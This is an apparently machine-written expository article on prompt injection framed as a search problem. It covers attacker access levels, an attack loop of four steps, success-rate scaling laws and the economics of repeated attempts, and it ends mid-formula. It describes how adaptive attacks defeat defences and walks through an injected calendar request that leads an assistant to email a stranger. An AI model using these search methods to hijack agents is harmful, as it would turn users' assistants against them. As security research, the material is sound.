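# Prompt injection as a search problem over prompt space: modelling assumptions and their limits

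## What it means to search for a prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The operator is the company that built a product around the model and wrote its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Security researchers have described the problem since 2022. OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in every edition since 2023 (Damianakis and Psounis, *SoK*, 2026). Since late 2025, both OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said that developers can contain the problem but not solve it.

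The weakness comes from the way a model takes in text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The system prompt, the user's request and any fetched documents then enter the model as one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). The model therefore processes an instruction hidden in a fetched document through the same mechanism as the user's own words.

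This matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them search a calendar, send an email or move money. The model reasons about the situation, calls a tool, takes in the result and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. In one mild test case that Hofer and colleagues used, a user asks an assistant who else is invited to a networking event on 26 May. The assistant looks up the event in the calendar, where someone else has written a request that it email a short, friendly greeting to a stranger. The attack fails if the assistant only answers the question, but succeeds if it also sends the greeting, which is harmless but which the user never asked for.

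The *target* here is the assistant together with its system prompt, its tools and any defences around it. The injection is *indirect* because it arrives in material that the assistant reads. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in, for instance to make a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. Chatbots that search the web also face indirect injection, but according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents are at greater risk because they fetch material from many sources on their own, chain tool calls and act with less supervision.

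A *jailbreak* is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, which Damianakis and Psounis attribute to people defining a jailbreak by its goal, defeating the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding somebody else's instruction. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is an injection that breaks no safety rule. The distinction matters in practice because researchers built most automatic search methods for jailbreaks. A jailbreak succeeds when the model goes along with a request, which it can do in many ways, whereas many injections against agents succeed only when the model calls one particular tool with the right details filled in. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) gives this as the reason jailbreak methods have carried over poorly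 to injection.

### The size of prompt space

Prompt space is the set of all texts that the attacker could submit. Suppose the attacker may write 20 tokens and the vocabulary holds 100,000. There are 100,000 choices for each position, which makes

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

different strings. Damianakis and Psounis do the same sum for 50 tokens and get $10^{250}$. A machine that had submitted a billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{27}$ of them. Nobody finds an injection by going through the list.

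The search is feasible because the attacker needs only one text that works, many different texts may do, and the ones that work seem to resemble each other. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injections lie in a modest number of separate regions, one for each way of building an attack. Rewording an attack would then lead to others in the same region, but seldom to another region. They tested part of this by having software represent attack texts as points in a mathematical space and group the points without any labels. The groups agreed with their own hand-built classification about halfway between chance and a perfect match, and only when they told the software to represent how a prompt was built rather than what it asked for. This is decent support for structure in the attacks people have already found, but it doesn't show what lies in regions nobody has searched.

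Successful prompt injections are rare even among serious attempts. In two public contests whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The share must be far smaller among random strings of tokens.

### The formal problem

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives an early formal definition of prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The target task consists of the user's instruction and data. The attacker alters the data so that the application carries out an injected task instead. This definition specifies what an injection is and how to verify one, but not how to find the altered data.

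Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, state the finding as a search. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the target, $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of outputs that the attacker would count as a success, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of inputs that the attacker may use. The task is to find a text $x$ such that

$$\mathcal{M}(x) \in \mathcal{G} \quad \text{with} \quad x \in \mathcal{C}.$$

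In the calendar example, $\mathcal{G}$ contains every run in which the assistant sends the greeting to the stranger, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every version of the calendar entry that the attacker could write. For text attacks, Zhang and colleagues keep the original prompt fixed and let the attacker add a suffix of limited length.

The choice of $\mathcal{C}$ is a modelling decision with large effects. *SecInfer* (2025) assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, the user's instruction and the defence it proposes, but can change only the data because developers control everything else. Hofer and colleagues fixed the wording of the attacker's request and let a program vary 30 tokens around it. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, and one group of tasks, the success rate ranged from about 3% to about 14% depending only on where those tokens could be placed. A low success rate may therefore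 reflect a narrow allowed set as much as a robust target.

The formula above treats the target as if it gave one fixed output for each input. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same text may work once and fail the next time. Damianakis and Psounis therefore have the attacker look for the text with the highest *chance* of success:

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr\left[\text{Judge}(R, O) = \text{True}\right].$$

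Here $V^k$ is the set of all strings of $k$ tokens, $R$ is the target's response to the injected text, $O$ is the attacker's objective, and Judge is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the response meets the objective. "Sup" means the highest value that any text in the set can approach.

Neither formula shows an attacker how to change a prompt that has failed, and practical methods often optimise something easier. In the half of their study that used a model's internals, Hofer and colleagues picked one desired output $y^*$ in advance and adjusted the attacker's tokens to make it as probable as possible. For $y^*$ they chose a sentence in which the agent announces that it will do what the attacker asks. The exact tool call would have been a more literal target, but it has to follow a strict machine format in which small errors make the call fail, and it did worse in their comparison. Chen and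 colleagues point out that a model may become more likely to agree without becoming more likely to make the right tool call. The search can then steadily improve its objective without making the attack more likely to succeed.

Hofer and colleagues also consider a harder version of the problem. Someone who plants text in an email seldom knows what the user will later ask the assistant, so the attacker wants a single text that works across many possible requests. To find one, the attacker maximises the sum of the text's probabilities of success over a collection of sample cases. Hofer and colleagues call this a *task-universal* attack, as opposed to a *single-task* attack.

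### What the attacker can see

How someone searches for a prompt injection depends on what information they get back after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access.

- With full access to the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, the attacker can compute gradients. A gradient shows how a slight change to each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of the wanted output. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this access.
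- With access to output probabilities, the attacker cannot look inside but gets numbers along with the reply, showing how likely the model was to produce each token. A small rise in the probability of the wanted output is a usable hint even when the visible reply has not changed.
- With text-only access, the attacker sees the reply and nothing else.

Zhang and colleagues call the text-only case the hardest and increasingly the most common, because many companies now deliberately withhold the probabilities. They describe two usual workarounds. The attacker can practise on a *surrogate*, a stand-in model they can inspect, and hope that the result carries over to the target. Or the attacker can have another language model grade the target's replies. Either way, the guidance comes from a model other than the target and may not match it. Zhang and colleagues instead propose asking the target itself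 which of two candidate texts is closer to the goal.

Many indirect attackers fall below all three levels. Whoever writes the calendar entry never sees the assistant's reply, which goes to the user. Such an attacker learns of a success only if the action leaves a trace they can see, such as the greeting arriving in an inbox they control. Chen and colleagues state that their method can train in any setting where the attacker can detect that the action took place. For other settings, they train on stand-in tasks and models and transfer the result. They also object that the search method of Nasr and colleagues lets the attacker see the target's full output, which an indirect attacker normally can't.

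An attacker's knowledge of the system's design is separate from their access to the model. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the tools and the prompt format, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Damianakis and Psounis assume that the attacker knows only roughly what kind of system prompt is in use. Success rates under these two assumptions measure different things.

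### One loop for four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues describe how the idea of treating an attack as a search came to language models from research on image classifiers. In ordinary computer security, people rather than algorithms find the best attacks, apart from a few cases that reduce to simple search, such as guessing passwords. Against image classifiers, however, gradient methods that needed little computation beat any human. The same research community then applied gradient methods to language models, where they have worked much less well. This is because the input is a string of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model's behaviour.

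In *The Attacker Moves Second* (listed for USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues find that nearly all attacks on language models share a loop of four steps, which are propose, score, select and update. They fit four families of attack into this loop.

| Family | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Use gradients to pick promising token swaps | Probability of the wanted output | Keep the best swaps | Edit the text and repeat |
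| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes candidates | A reward based on the target's behaviour | Favour high-reward candidates | Adjust the attacker model's weights |
| Search-based | A language model or random edits vary earlier texts | A grader model or classifier | Keep a pool of high scorers | Change the pool and the instructions for the next variations |
| Human | A person writes or edits a text | The person or an automatic check looks at the result | The person picks what seems promising | The person thinks again |

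The last three families can do without gradients. Methods that use only the target's outputs go by the name of *gradient-free search*.

In the calendar example, one turn of the loop might start with an attacker who has a test copy of the assistant and a handful of candidate texts, all of which have failed so far. In the *propose* step, a program writes eight variations on these texts. In the *score* step, the attacker runs the assistant on each variation. Suppose the assistant ignores the planted request six times, warns the user about an odd calendar entry once, and once begins to prepare an email to the stranger but then drops it. All eight score zero on the strict test of whether the greeting went out, but a grader that gives credit for partial progress would rank the variation that led to the abandoned email highest. In the *select* step, the attacker keeps that variation and perhaps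 one or two others for variety. In the *update* step, these join the pool from which the next eight variations will come or, in reinforcement learning, the attacker model's weights shift so that similar texts become more likely.

Without partial credit, all eight candidates in this turn would count as identical failures, and the search would have no reason to prefer one over another. This is called a *sparse reward*, and Chen and colleagues regard it as the central obstacle to learning injections automatically, since random candidates almost never succeed. But the grader that gives partial credit can be wrong. Hofer and colleagues checked their grader against a program that inspects what the agent actually did. Against Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks that the grader marked as successes had worked. A search that relies on such a grader will sometimes stop early with a text that does not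 work.

The four families use their attempts very differently. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard gradient method, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Their own reinforcement-learning attacker made 160 submissions per case, in 32 sessions of five rounds each. Between rounds, it could reflect on the last reply and its score.

Nasr and colleagues used the loop to build *adaptive* attacks, which adjust to the particular defence they face, and these broke most of the 12 defences they tested. Human contestants, working by hand, also got past every defence they faced. The loop describes well what these attackers have in common, but it explains less about how they succeed, especially when the attackers are people, since nearly any trial and error can be described as proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. Nasr and colleagues conclude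 that testing language-model defences is more like ordinary computer security, where experts handcraft attacks for one system, than like the image research that gave the field its algorithms.

### Counting successes and attempts

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which it succeeds. Because an attacker needs only one success, researchers also use ASR@N, the share of cases in which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. For example, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

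The two measures can differ widely. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, using one language model to write candidate injections and another to grade them. The single-task version of their method had an ASR of 4.5%, and the task-universal version had 4.7%. But the single-task version succeeded at least once in four tries on about 14% of the pairs, compared with 30% for the universal version. The single-task successes came repeatedly from the same few pairs, while the universal ones were spread thinly over about twice as many.

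It also matters what counts as one attempt. The $N$ in that study is four, but each of the four tries is a complete search that keeps up to eight candidates, writes three variations on each and runs for five rounds, so a single try can take dozens of submissions to the target. The same "@4" in a study that submits four fixed texts would describe a much weaker attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) accordingly pairs the probability of success with the complexity of the attack, since an attack that is sure to succeed is no practical threat if it needs an infeasible amount of resources.

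The *budget* is the number of attempts, or the money, that an attacker can spend. Chen and colleagues allowed 260 queries for each pair of tasks, about a thousandth of what standard GCG uses. That many queries can cover only a negligible part of $10^{100}$ strings, so a search's success depends mostly on where its proposals come from and how much it learns from each reply.

### What the model takes for granted

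Together, the formal problem, the loop and the success rates model the attacker. This model rests on several assumptions, which are mostly implicit in the formulas.

1. Attempts are comparable, so that it makes sense to count them. The simplest calculations go further and assume that they are independent, each with the same chance of success whatever happened before. An attacker who learns from failures breaks independence on purpose. The GPT-5 results also show that the chance differs greatly from one case to the next.

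2. Replies carry usable signal. A search improves on guessing only if a failed attempt gives some indication of where to try next, and if texts that resemble each other tend to get similar results. The jumpy response to small changes of wording speaks against this, and the success of adaptive attacks speaks for it.

3. The attacker sees the outcome. This is true of anyone who types a direct injection into a chat window. It is doubtful for the author of a planted email or web page, and it may hold only on the attacker's own test copy, which need not behave like the real system.

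4. Attempts are cheap, and nobody notices them. Nothing in the formal problem charges for a query or ends the search when an operator becomes suspicious. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources deliberately, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all and not how much breaking it costs. That is the right assumption for judging a defence. As a forecast of what attackers will do to a live service, it is weak.

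5. The target is *stationary*, meaning that its chance of falling to a given text does not change over time. The probability that Damianakis and Psounis maximise has no date attached. Operators, however, replace models, rewrite system prompts and add filters, and the 2025 update to the international report found that success rates for prompt injection had been declining as developers trained their models to resist it. A score that an attacker recorded last month may describe a system that no longer exists.

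## Theory: how success grows with repeated attempts

In the simplest search, an attacker submits a text and, if it fails, submits it again or draws another from the same source, without learning from the failure. This can work because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computes. A setting called the *temperature* controls how far these picks may stray from the most likely token. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, Selvi (2024) showed an injection that failed once and worked when he sent the identical text again. He advised security testers to repeat every attempt and to verify every apparent success, since models sometimes invent the evidence a tester hopes to see.

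### A fixed chance per attempt

Suppose that each attempt on the calendar assistant has the same chance $p$ of success, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all of $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 1\%$, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. Each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially. The number of attempts needed for the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/p$, here 100.

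### Why averages rise more slowly

Most of the evidence on repetition comes from jailbreaks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues used a program that made small random changes to the surface of a forbidden request, sent each version to the target and stopped at the first success. The successes gave little information that could guide a search, because the changes that worked had no significant relationship to the content of the request, and the models could not tell successful versions from failures when asked to compare them.

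The exponential formula should suit such an attack well, but it did not fit the averages. Across the whole set of requests, the success rate instead followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a\,N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the kind of input. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of requests that have survived so far. That share therefore falls as a power of $N$, which is much slower than an exponential fall.

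Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted the same data one request at a time and found that each request followed the exponential formula. The power law appeared only in the average, because the chance that a single attempt would succeed varied enormously between requests.

When the chance of success per attempt varies between cases, average success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every case had the average chance. Suppose the chance per attempt is 50% in an easy case, 5% in a middle case and 0.5% in a hard case, an average of 18.5%. After ten attempts, the attack has almost certainly succeeded in the easy case, and the probability that it has succeeded is 40% in the middle case and 5% in the hard one. The average is 48%, compared with 87% for three cases that each had an 18.5% chance per attempt.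 After 100 attempts the average is 80%, and the hard case accounts for nearly all of the remaining 20%.

The shape of the average success curve over many cases depends on how many of them have a success chance per attempt close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears if the density of cases with a small success chance $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. This also explains why, in the original data, the success rate against Llama 3 8B was an exception and rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of nearly immune cases to slow the average down.

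It is less clear why real test sets have this spread. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that form a striking pattern. If so, the exponent reflects the test set as much as the model.

When the success probability $p$ varies across cases and later attempts are no better than the first, the simple formula, applied to the first-try success rate, gives an upper bound on the expected ASR@$N$. This is because $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average over the cases is never smaller than its value at the average $p$. An attacker whose expected ASR@$N$ exceeds this bound must have improved his attempts.

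### The Beta-mixture law

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume each case has its own fixed chance $\theta$ of success on each attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more cases have a chance near zero.

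In a case with chance $\theta$, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. The Beta distribution weights such a case in proportion to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, and multiplying by the chance of total failure only raises the second exponent, to $\beta+N-1$. Averaging over the cases therefore gives the share that survives:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^{\beta+N-1}\,\theta^{\alpha-1}\,d\theta=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

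Dividing by $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. The integral has the same form as the one that defines $B$, with $\beta+N$ in place of $\beta$. Writing $B$ in terms of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial to fractions, and approximating for large $N$, gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

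This is a power law with exponent $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means that resistance wears down faster. (One remark in the paper puts this the wrong way round, against its own theorem.)

Feng and colleagues used $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in a simulation and did not measure these values on a real model. With these values, the average chance of success per attempt is $0.4/4.4$, or 9.1%. The table compares cases whose chances vary in this way with cases that all have a 9.1% chance.

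| Attempts | ASR, all cases equal | ASR, Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89.4% |

The two sets can be told apart after a hundred attempts, but not after one. In the Beta set, about 30% of cases have a chance of success below 1% per attempt, and about 12% have a chance below 0.1%. These cases make up most of those that survive repeated attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 60% of the remaining cases, so removing the last few percent takes a very large number of attempts.

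Under the same model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after $n$ failures is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+n)$. In the example, this chance starts at 9.1% and drops to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred. The case itself doesn't change, but repeated failure is evidence that it was hard from the start, which matters to anyone deciding when to give up.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

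Feng and colleagues tested the law on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They ran three jailbreak methods against two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and had two classifiers judge the replies, which makes 12 combinations. For every request they collected 10,000 attempts and so had a reliable value for ASR@1000. They then took just 100 of these attempts per request, fitted $\alpha$ to them and extrapolated with

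$$\text{ASR@}N\approx1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad n=100.$$

The forecasts missed the true ASR@1000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the usual method. The paper's introduction gives the forecasts' average error as 1.25, but the 12 rows of its results table average 1.66.

The usual method does badly because it treats each request's success rate over the 100 attempts as its true chance of success. A request that never succeeded is then assumed never to succeed. But if a request has a true chance of 0.5% per attempt, all 100 attempts will fail about 61% of the time, while 1,000 attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time. The Beta model allows for such requests by estimating how many there are.

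Feng and colleagues also inverted the formula to predict how many attempts an attacker needs for an ASR of 95%. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the measured values were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are accurate enough for planning a security test, though the largest error, about a fifth, is not small.

The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nine of the 12 forecasts were below the true value, one matched it and two were above. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate but do not determine its cause.

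A possible cause is that the true curve isn't a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the logarithm of the success chance roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Such a distribution has fewer nearly immune requests than a Beta distribution. The exponent then grows roughly with the logarithm of $N$, and a forecaster who fixes it at its value for 100 attempts will predict too few successes at 1,000. That would fit the bias in SABER, although Biroli did not test his model on the same data.

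Biroli fitted his five-parameter model to open language models with three to nine billion parameters, using at most 100 variations of each request, and it predicted the success rate at 10,000 variations. Most of his experiments added random noise directly to the language model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker cannot do, but he found the same structure with random changes to the letters. He also suggests that the switch from a power law to an exponential reported at very large budgets may come from the limited number of requests in a test set. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the average must follow that request's exponential curve.

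### Rankings that reverse

Because the exponent differs between attacks, an attack that is better on the first attempt may be worse after a thousand. Feng and colleagues observed this against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, beat random changes to the text on the first attempt. The random changes overtook it at 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

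The fitted values of $\alpha$, 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes, explain the reversal. A tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 31% of the remaining requests for ADV-LLM and about 57% for the random changes. ADV-LLM breaks many requests almost at once, and further attempts add little.

The ranking of defences can also change with repeated attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the model Gemma-2-9B using 100 forbidden requests, each tried 100 times. A self-check, in which the model examines its own input before answering, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests against the self-check and on 10 against the classifier, because the classifier's roughly 440 failures were concentrated on those 10 requests, while the self-check's roughly 20 were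 spread over 12. If all requests had been equally hard, the classifier would have failed on about 99 of them. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence is better, even though their per-attempt failure rates differed more than twentyfold.

In real prompt injection, the ranking of targets by robustness can also change with repeated attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts in which the attacker could revise the text. The first attempt succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, which makes GPT-5.5 look four times as robust. After revision, the rates were 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.7% for Sonnet 5.

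### Testing independence

Both the simple formula and the Beta mixture assume that attempts on the same case are independent and have the same probability of success. This assumption can fail in several ways.

Repeated attempts may not be independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that their hundred attempts were in effect one attempt copied a hundred times, because they had sent the same text to a target with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. They recommend counting how many replies differ. When they reran everything at temperature 1, 97% to 100% of the replies differed. This check doesn't work when a filter blocks the request, because the filter sends the same refusal every time and identical replies then mean that the defence is working.

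However, a temperature of 0 does not always make replies identical. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching replies 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.5%. An attacker who resends a fixed prompt to such a service may therefore get a new random sample even at temperature 0.

The judge can also add randomness. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four jailbreak methods against open models and had a judge model assess the results repeatedly. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 points in every configuration. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the stricter requirement didn't lower the rate, so the instability came from the judge, not the target.

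Repetition makes such errors worse. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a success in 0.5% of failed attempts, independently each time. After 1,000 attempts on a case where no attack can succeed, there is a 99% chance that the judge has reported at least one success. The ASR@$N$ curve may then climb towards 100% however the target responds. Feng and colleagues kept their judges at temperature 0, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. Tests of agents can avoid most of the problem by checking whether the agent actually took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

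For prompt injection itself there is one direct measurement, on a very weak target. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) planted a harmless tool call in a summarising task for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Outcomes varied between prompts 1.24 times as much as they would if attempts were independent. The estimated success rate after ten attempts was 99.6% with varied prompts and 93.6% with a single prompt resent each time. The gap suggests that each wording has its own chance of success, and that an attacker who changes the wording avoids getting stuck with a bad one. But the study took only two samples per prompt, so the ten-attempt figures are calculated, and there are few hard cases to find in a model that follows nearly half of the injections.

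The limit on blind repetition provides a test for stronger targets. The table compares the measured rate with the highest rate that 64 equally good attempts could reach, calculated from the first-attempt rates in *BrowseSafe++*.

| Target | First attempt | Limit for 64 blind attempts | Measured, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
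| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |

All the targets here except Sonnet 5 exceed the limit, and so does the seventh, a Gemini 3.5 model, by less than a point. GPT-5.5's first-attempt rate is only five tasks out of 1,024, but even if the true rate were twice as high, the limit would be about 47%. So against most of these agents, later attempts were better than the first. The attacker may have learned from the replies, or the first injections may have been so unusually poor that almost any fresh text would have improved on them. The rates alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

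Sonnet 5 shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that some cases are much easier to attack than others. Attacks succeeded on 40.6% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 7.9% when they had to change something in an application.

Human attackers' results don't fit a single fixed chance of success per attempt either. A geometric distribution with a small $p$ has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, but in the contest that *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes, successful teams facing one type of defence made 89 submissions on average before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426.

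### Why successes come early

Attackers who refine their prompts tend to succeed early or not at all. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. His strongest method was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, a scorer ranks the replies, and the attacker develops the most promising versions for up to three steps. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because his panel of judges confirmed different totals, 393 and 685 jailbreaks.

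Franco concludes that deeper refinement brings diminishing returns. That may be right, but successes would also be concentrated in the early steps if refinement did nothing. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, suppose an attacker makes 12 blind attempts in three rounds of four. Of the cases where the attacker succeeds, 58% succeed in the first round, 26% in the second and 16% in the third, because the easy cases tend to succeed first and leave the harder ones for later rounds. Each of Franco's steps also contains several attempts, so success at step one needn't mean success on the first attempt.

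Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing refinement with the same number of attempts made without feedback. Franco comes close with a method that rephrases each request persuasively once and never looks at a reply. Against Fable 5, this method succeeded on 0.4% of requests and the tree search on 5.0%. Against its successor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 7.6% and 8.8%, so search added much less. However, the tree search also made more attempts, and Franco changed the attacker model between the two rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback.

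In indirect prompt injection, the evidence for refinement looks stronger. *IterInject* (2026) improved injections step by step against four models and found its first success at step three on average. Yet 616 of its 635 successes were cases where the starting prompts alone had failed. These results are hard to reconcile for one target, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its average first success came at step 1.62, although step one is the starting prompt and nearly all the successes supposedly needed more than that. The study may have measured its baseline separately. Even so, a search can succeed within a few steps and still depend on its revisions.

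### What a fitted law cannot predict

A fitted curve applies only to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of cases. Among the combinations that passed the check by Feng and colleagues, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 on the same 159 requests. Changing only the judge lowered ASR@1000 for random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B from 97.6% to 88.0%. Feng and colleagues warn that the parameters are not universal constants and that extrapolations may change with the set of requests. They tested only one jailbreak benchmark, and injections against agents may have a different spread of difficulty.

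The Beta law also implies that an attack on any case will eventually succeed, because it gives no case a success chance of exactly zero. Some cases do have zero chance. For example, if the calendar assistant has no tool for sending email, no number of attempts will make it send the greeting. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share $\pi$ of cases is immune, so the ASR levels off at $1-\pi$. But 100 attempts can hardly distinguish an immune case from one with a success chance of one in 10,000, and the two lead to very different forecasts for an attacker who can make 100,000 attempts.

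A law for blind attempts also does not extend to an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, which is why Biroli excludes iterative methods from his model. For such attackers it is safer to measure the curve directly, as *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) does by counting the share of scenarios in which the first $k$ adaptive attempts all fail. This measures resistance only up to the number of attempts tested.

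Finally, these laws describe averages, while an operator often has a single system to protect. With an ASR@1000 of 89% across a test set, a particular assistant could still be compromised on the second attempt or resist attacks for a year. The operator would have to attack that assistant repeatedly to find out, and a long run of failures would lower the estimated chance of a successful attack but not bring it to zero.

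## Theory: the cost of an attempt and when to stop

The laws of repeated attempts give the chance of success after any number of tries, but not how many tries an attacker will make. That number depends on the cost of an attempt, $c$, and the value of a success to the attacker, $V$.

The basic theory comes from economics. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) considered a searcher facing closed boxes with unknown prizes. She pays a fee to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize she has found. Weitzman proved that she can search optimally using one number for each box, its *reservation price*, which is the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box with that prize as a fallback. She opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of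 every closed box.

For an attacker, each box is a technique. If technique $i$ works with probability $p_i$ and costs $c_i$, and every success is worth the same $V$, the reservation price is

$$z_i = V-\frac{c_i}{p_i}.$$

The attacker should therefore start with the technique that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose that resending a known text costs one cent and works 1% of the time, while a tailored text costs 50 cents and works 10% of the time. The resend should come first because it offers five times the chance of success per dollar. If a success is worth less than $5, the tailored text has a negative reservation price and isn't worth trying. In general, a technique is worth trying only if $p_i$ is above $c_i/V$.

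When the rewards differ in size, it makes sense to try for large but unlikely ones earlier. In one of Weitzman's examples, a firm can develop a process that will save 100 or 55 with equal probability, or a slower and slightly more expensive one that has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safer project is worth more on its own, yet the firm should try the riskier one first, because a big win would end the search. An attacker who could go after either a password or a harmless email may have the same reason to try for the password first.

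Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent, so a disappointing box gives no information about the next one. He acknowledged that his model left out learning about related odds, and warned that his rule does not readily generalise. Repeated attempts on one assistant violate the independence assumption, because each failure is evidence that the assistant is hard to attack.

### When a blind attacker should give up

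The Beta model from the previous section describes this kind of learning. After $n$ failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability

$$p_n=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

That attempt brings in $p_nV$ on average and costs $c$. It pays for itself as long as $p_n>c/V$, so the attacker should stop at the first $n$ for which

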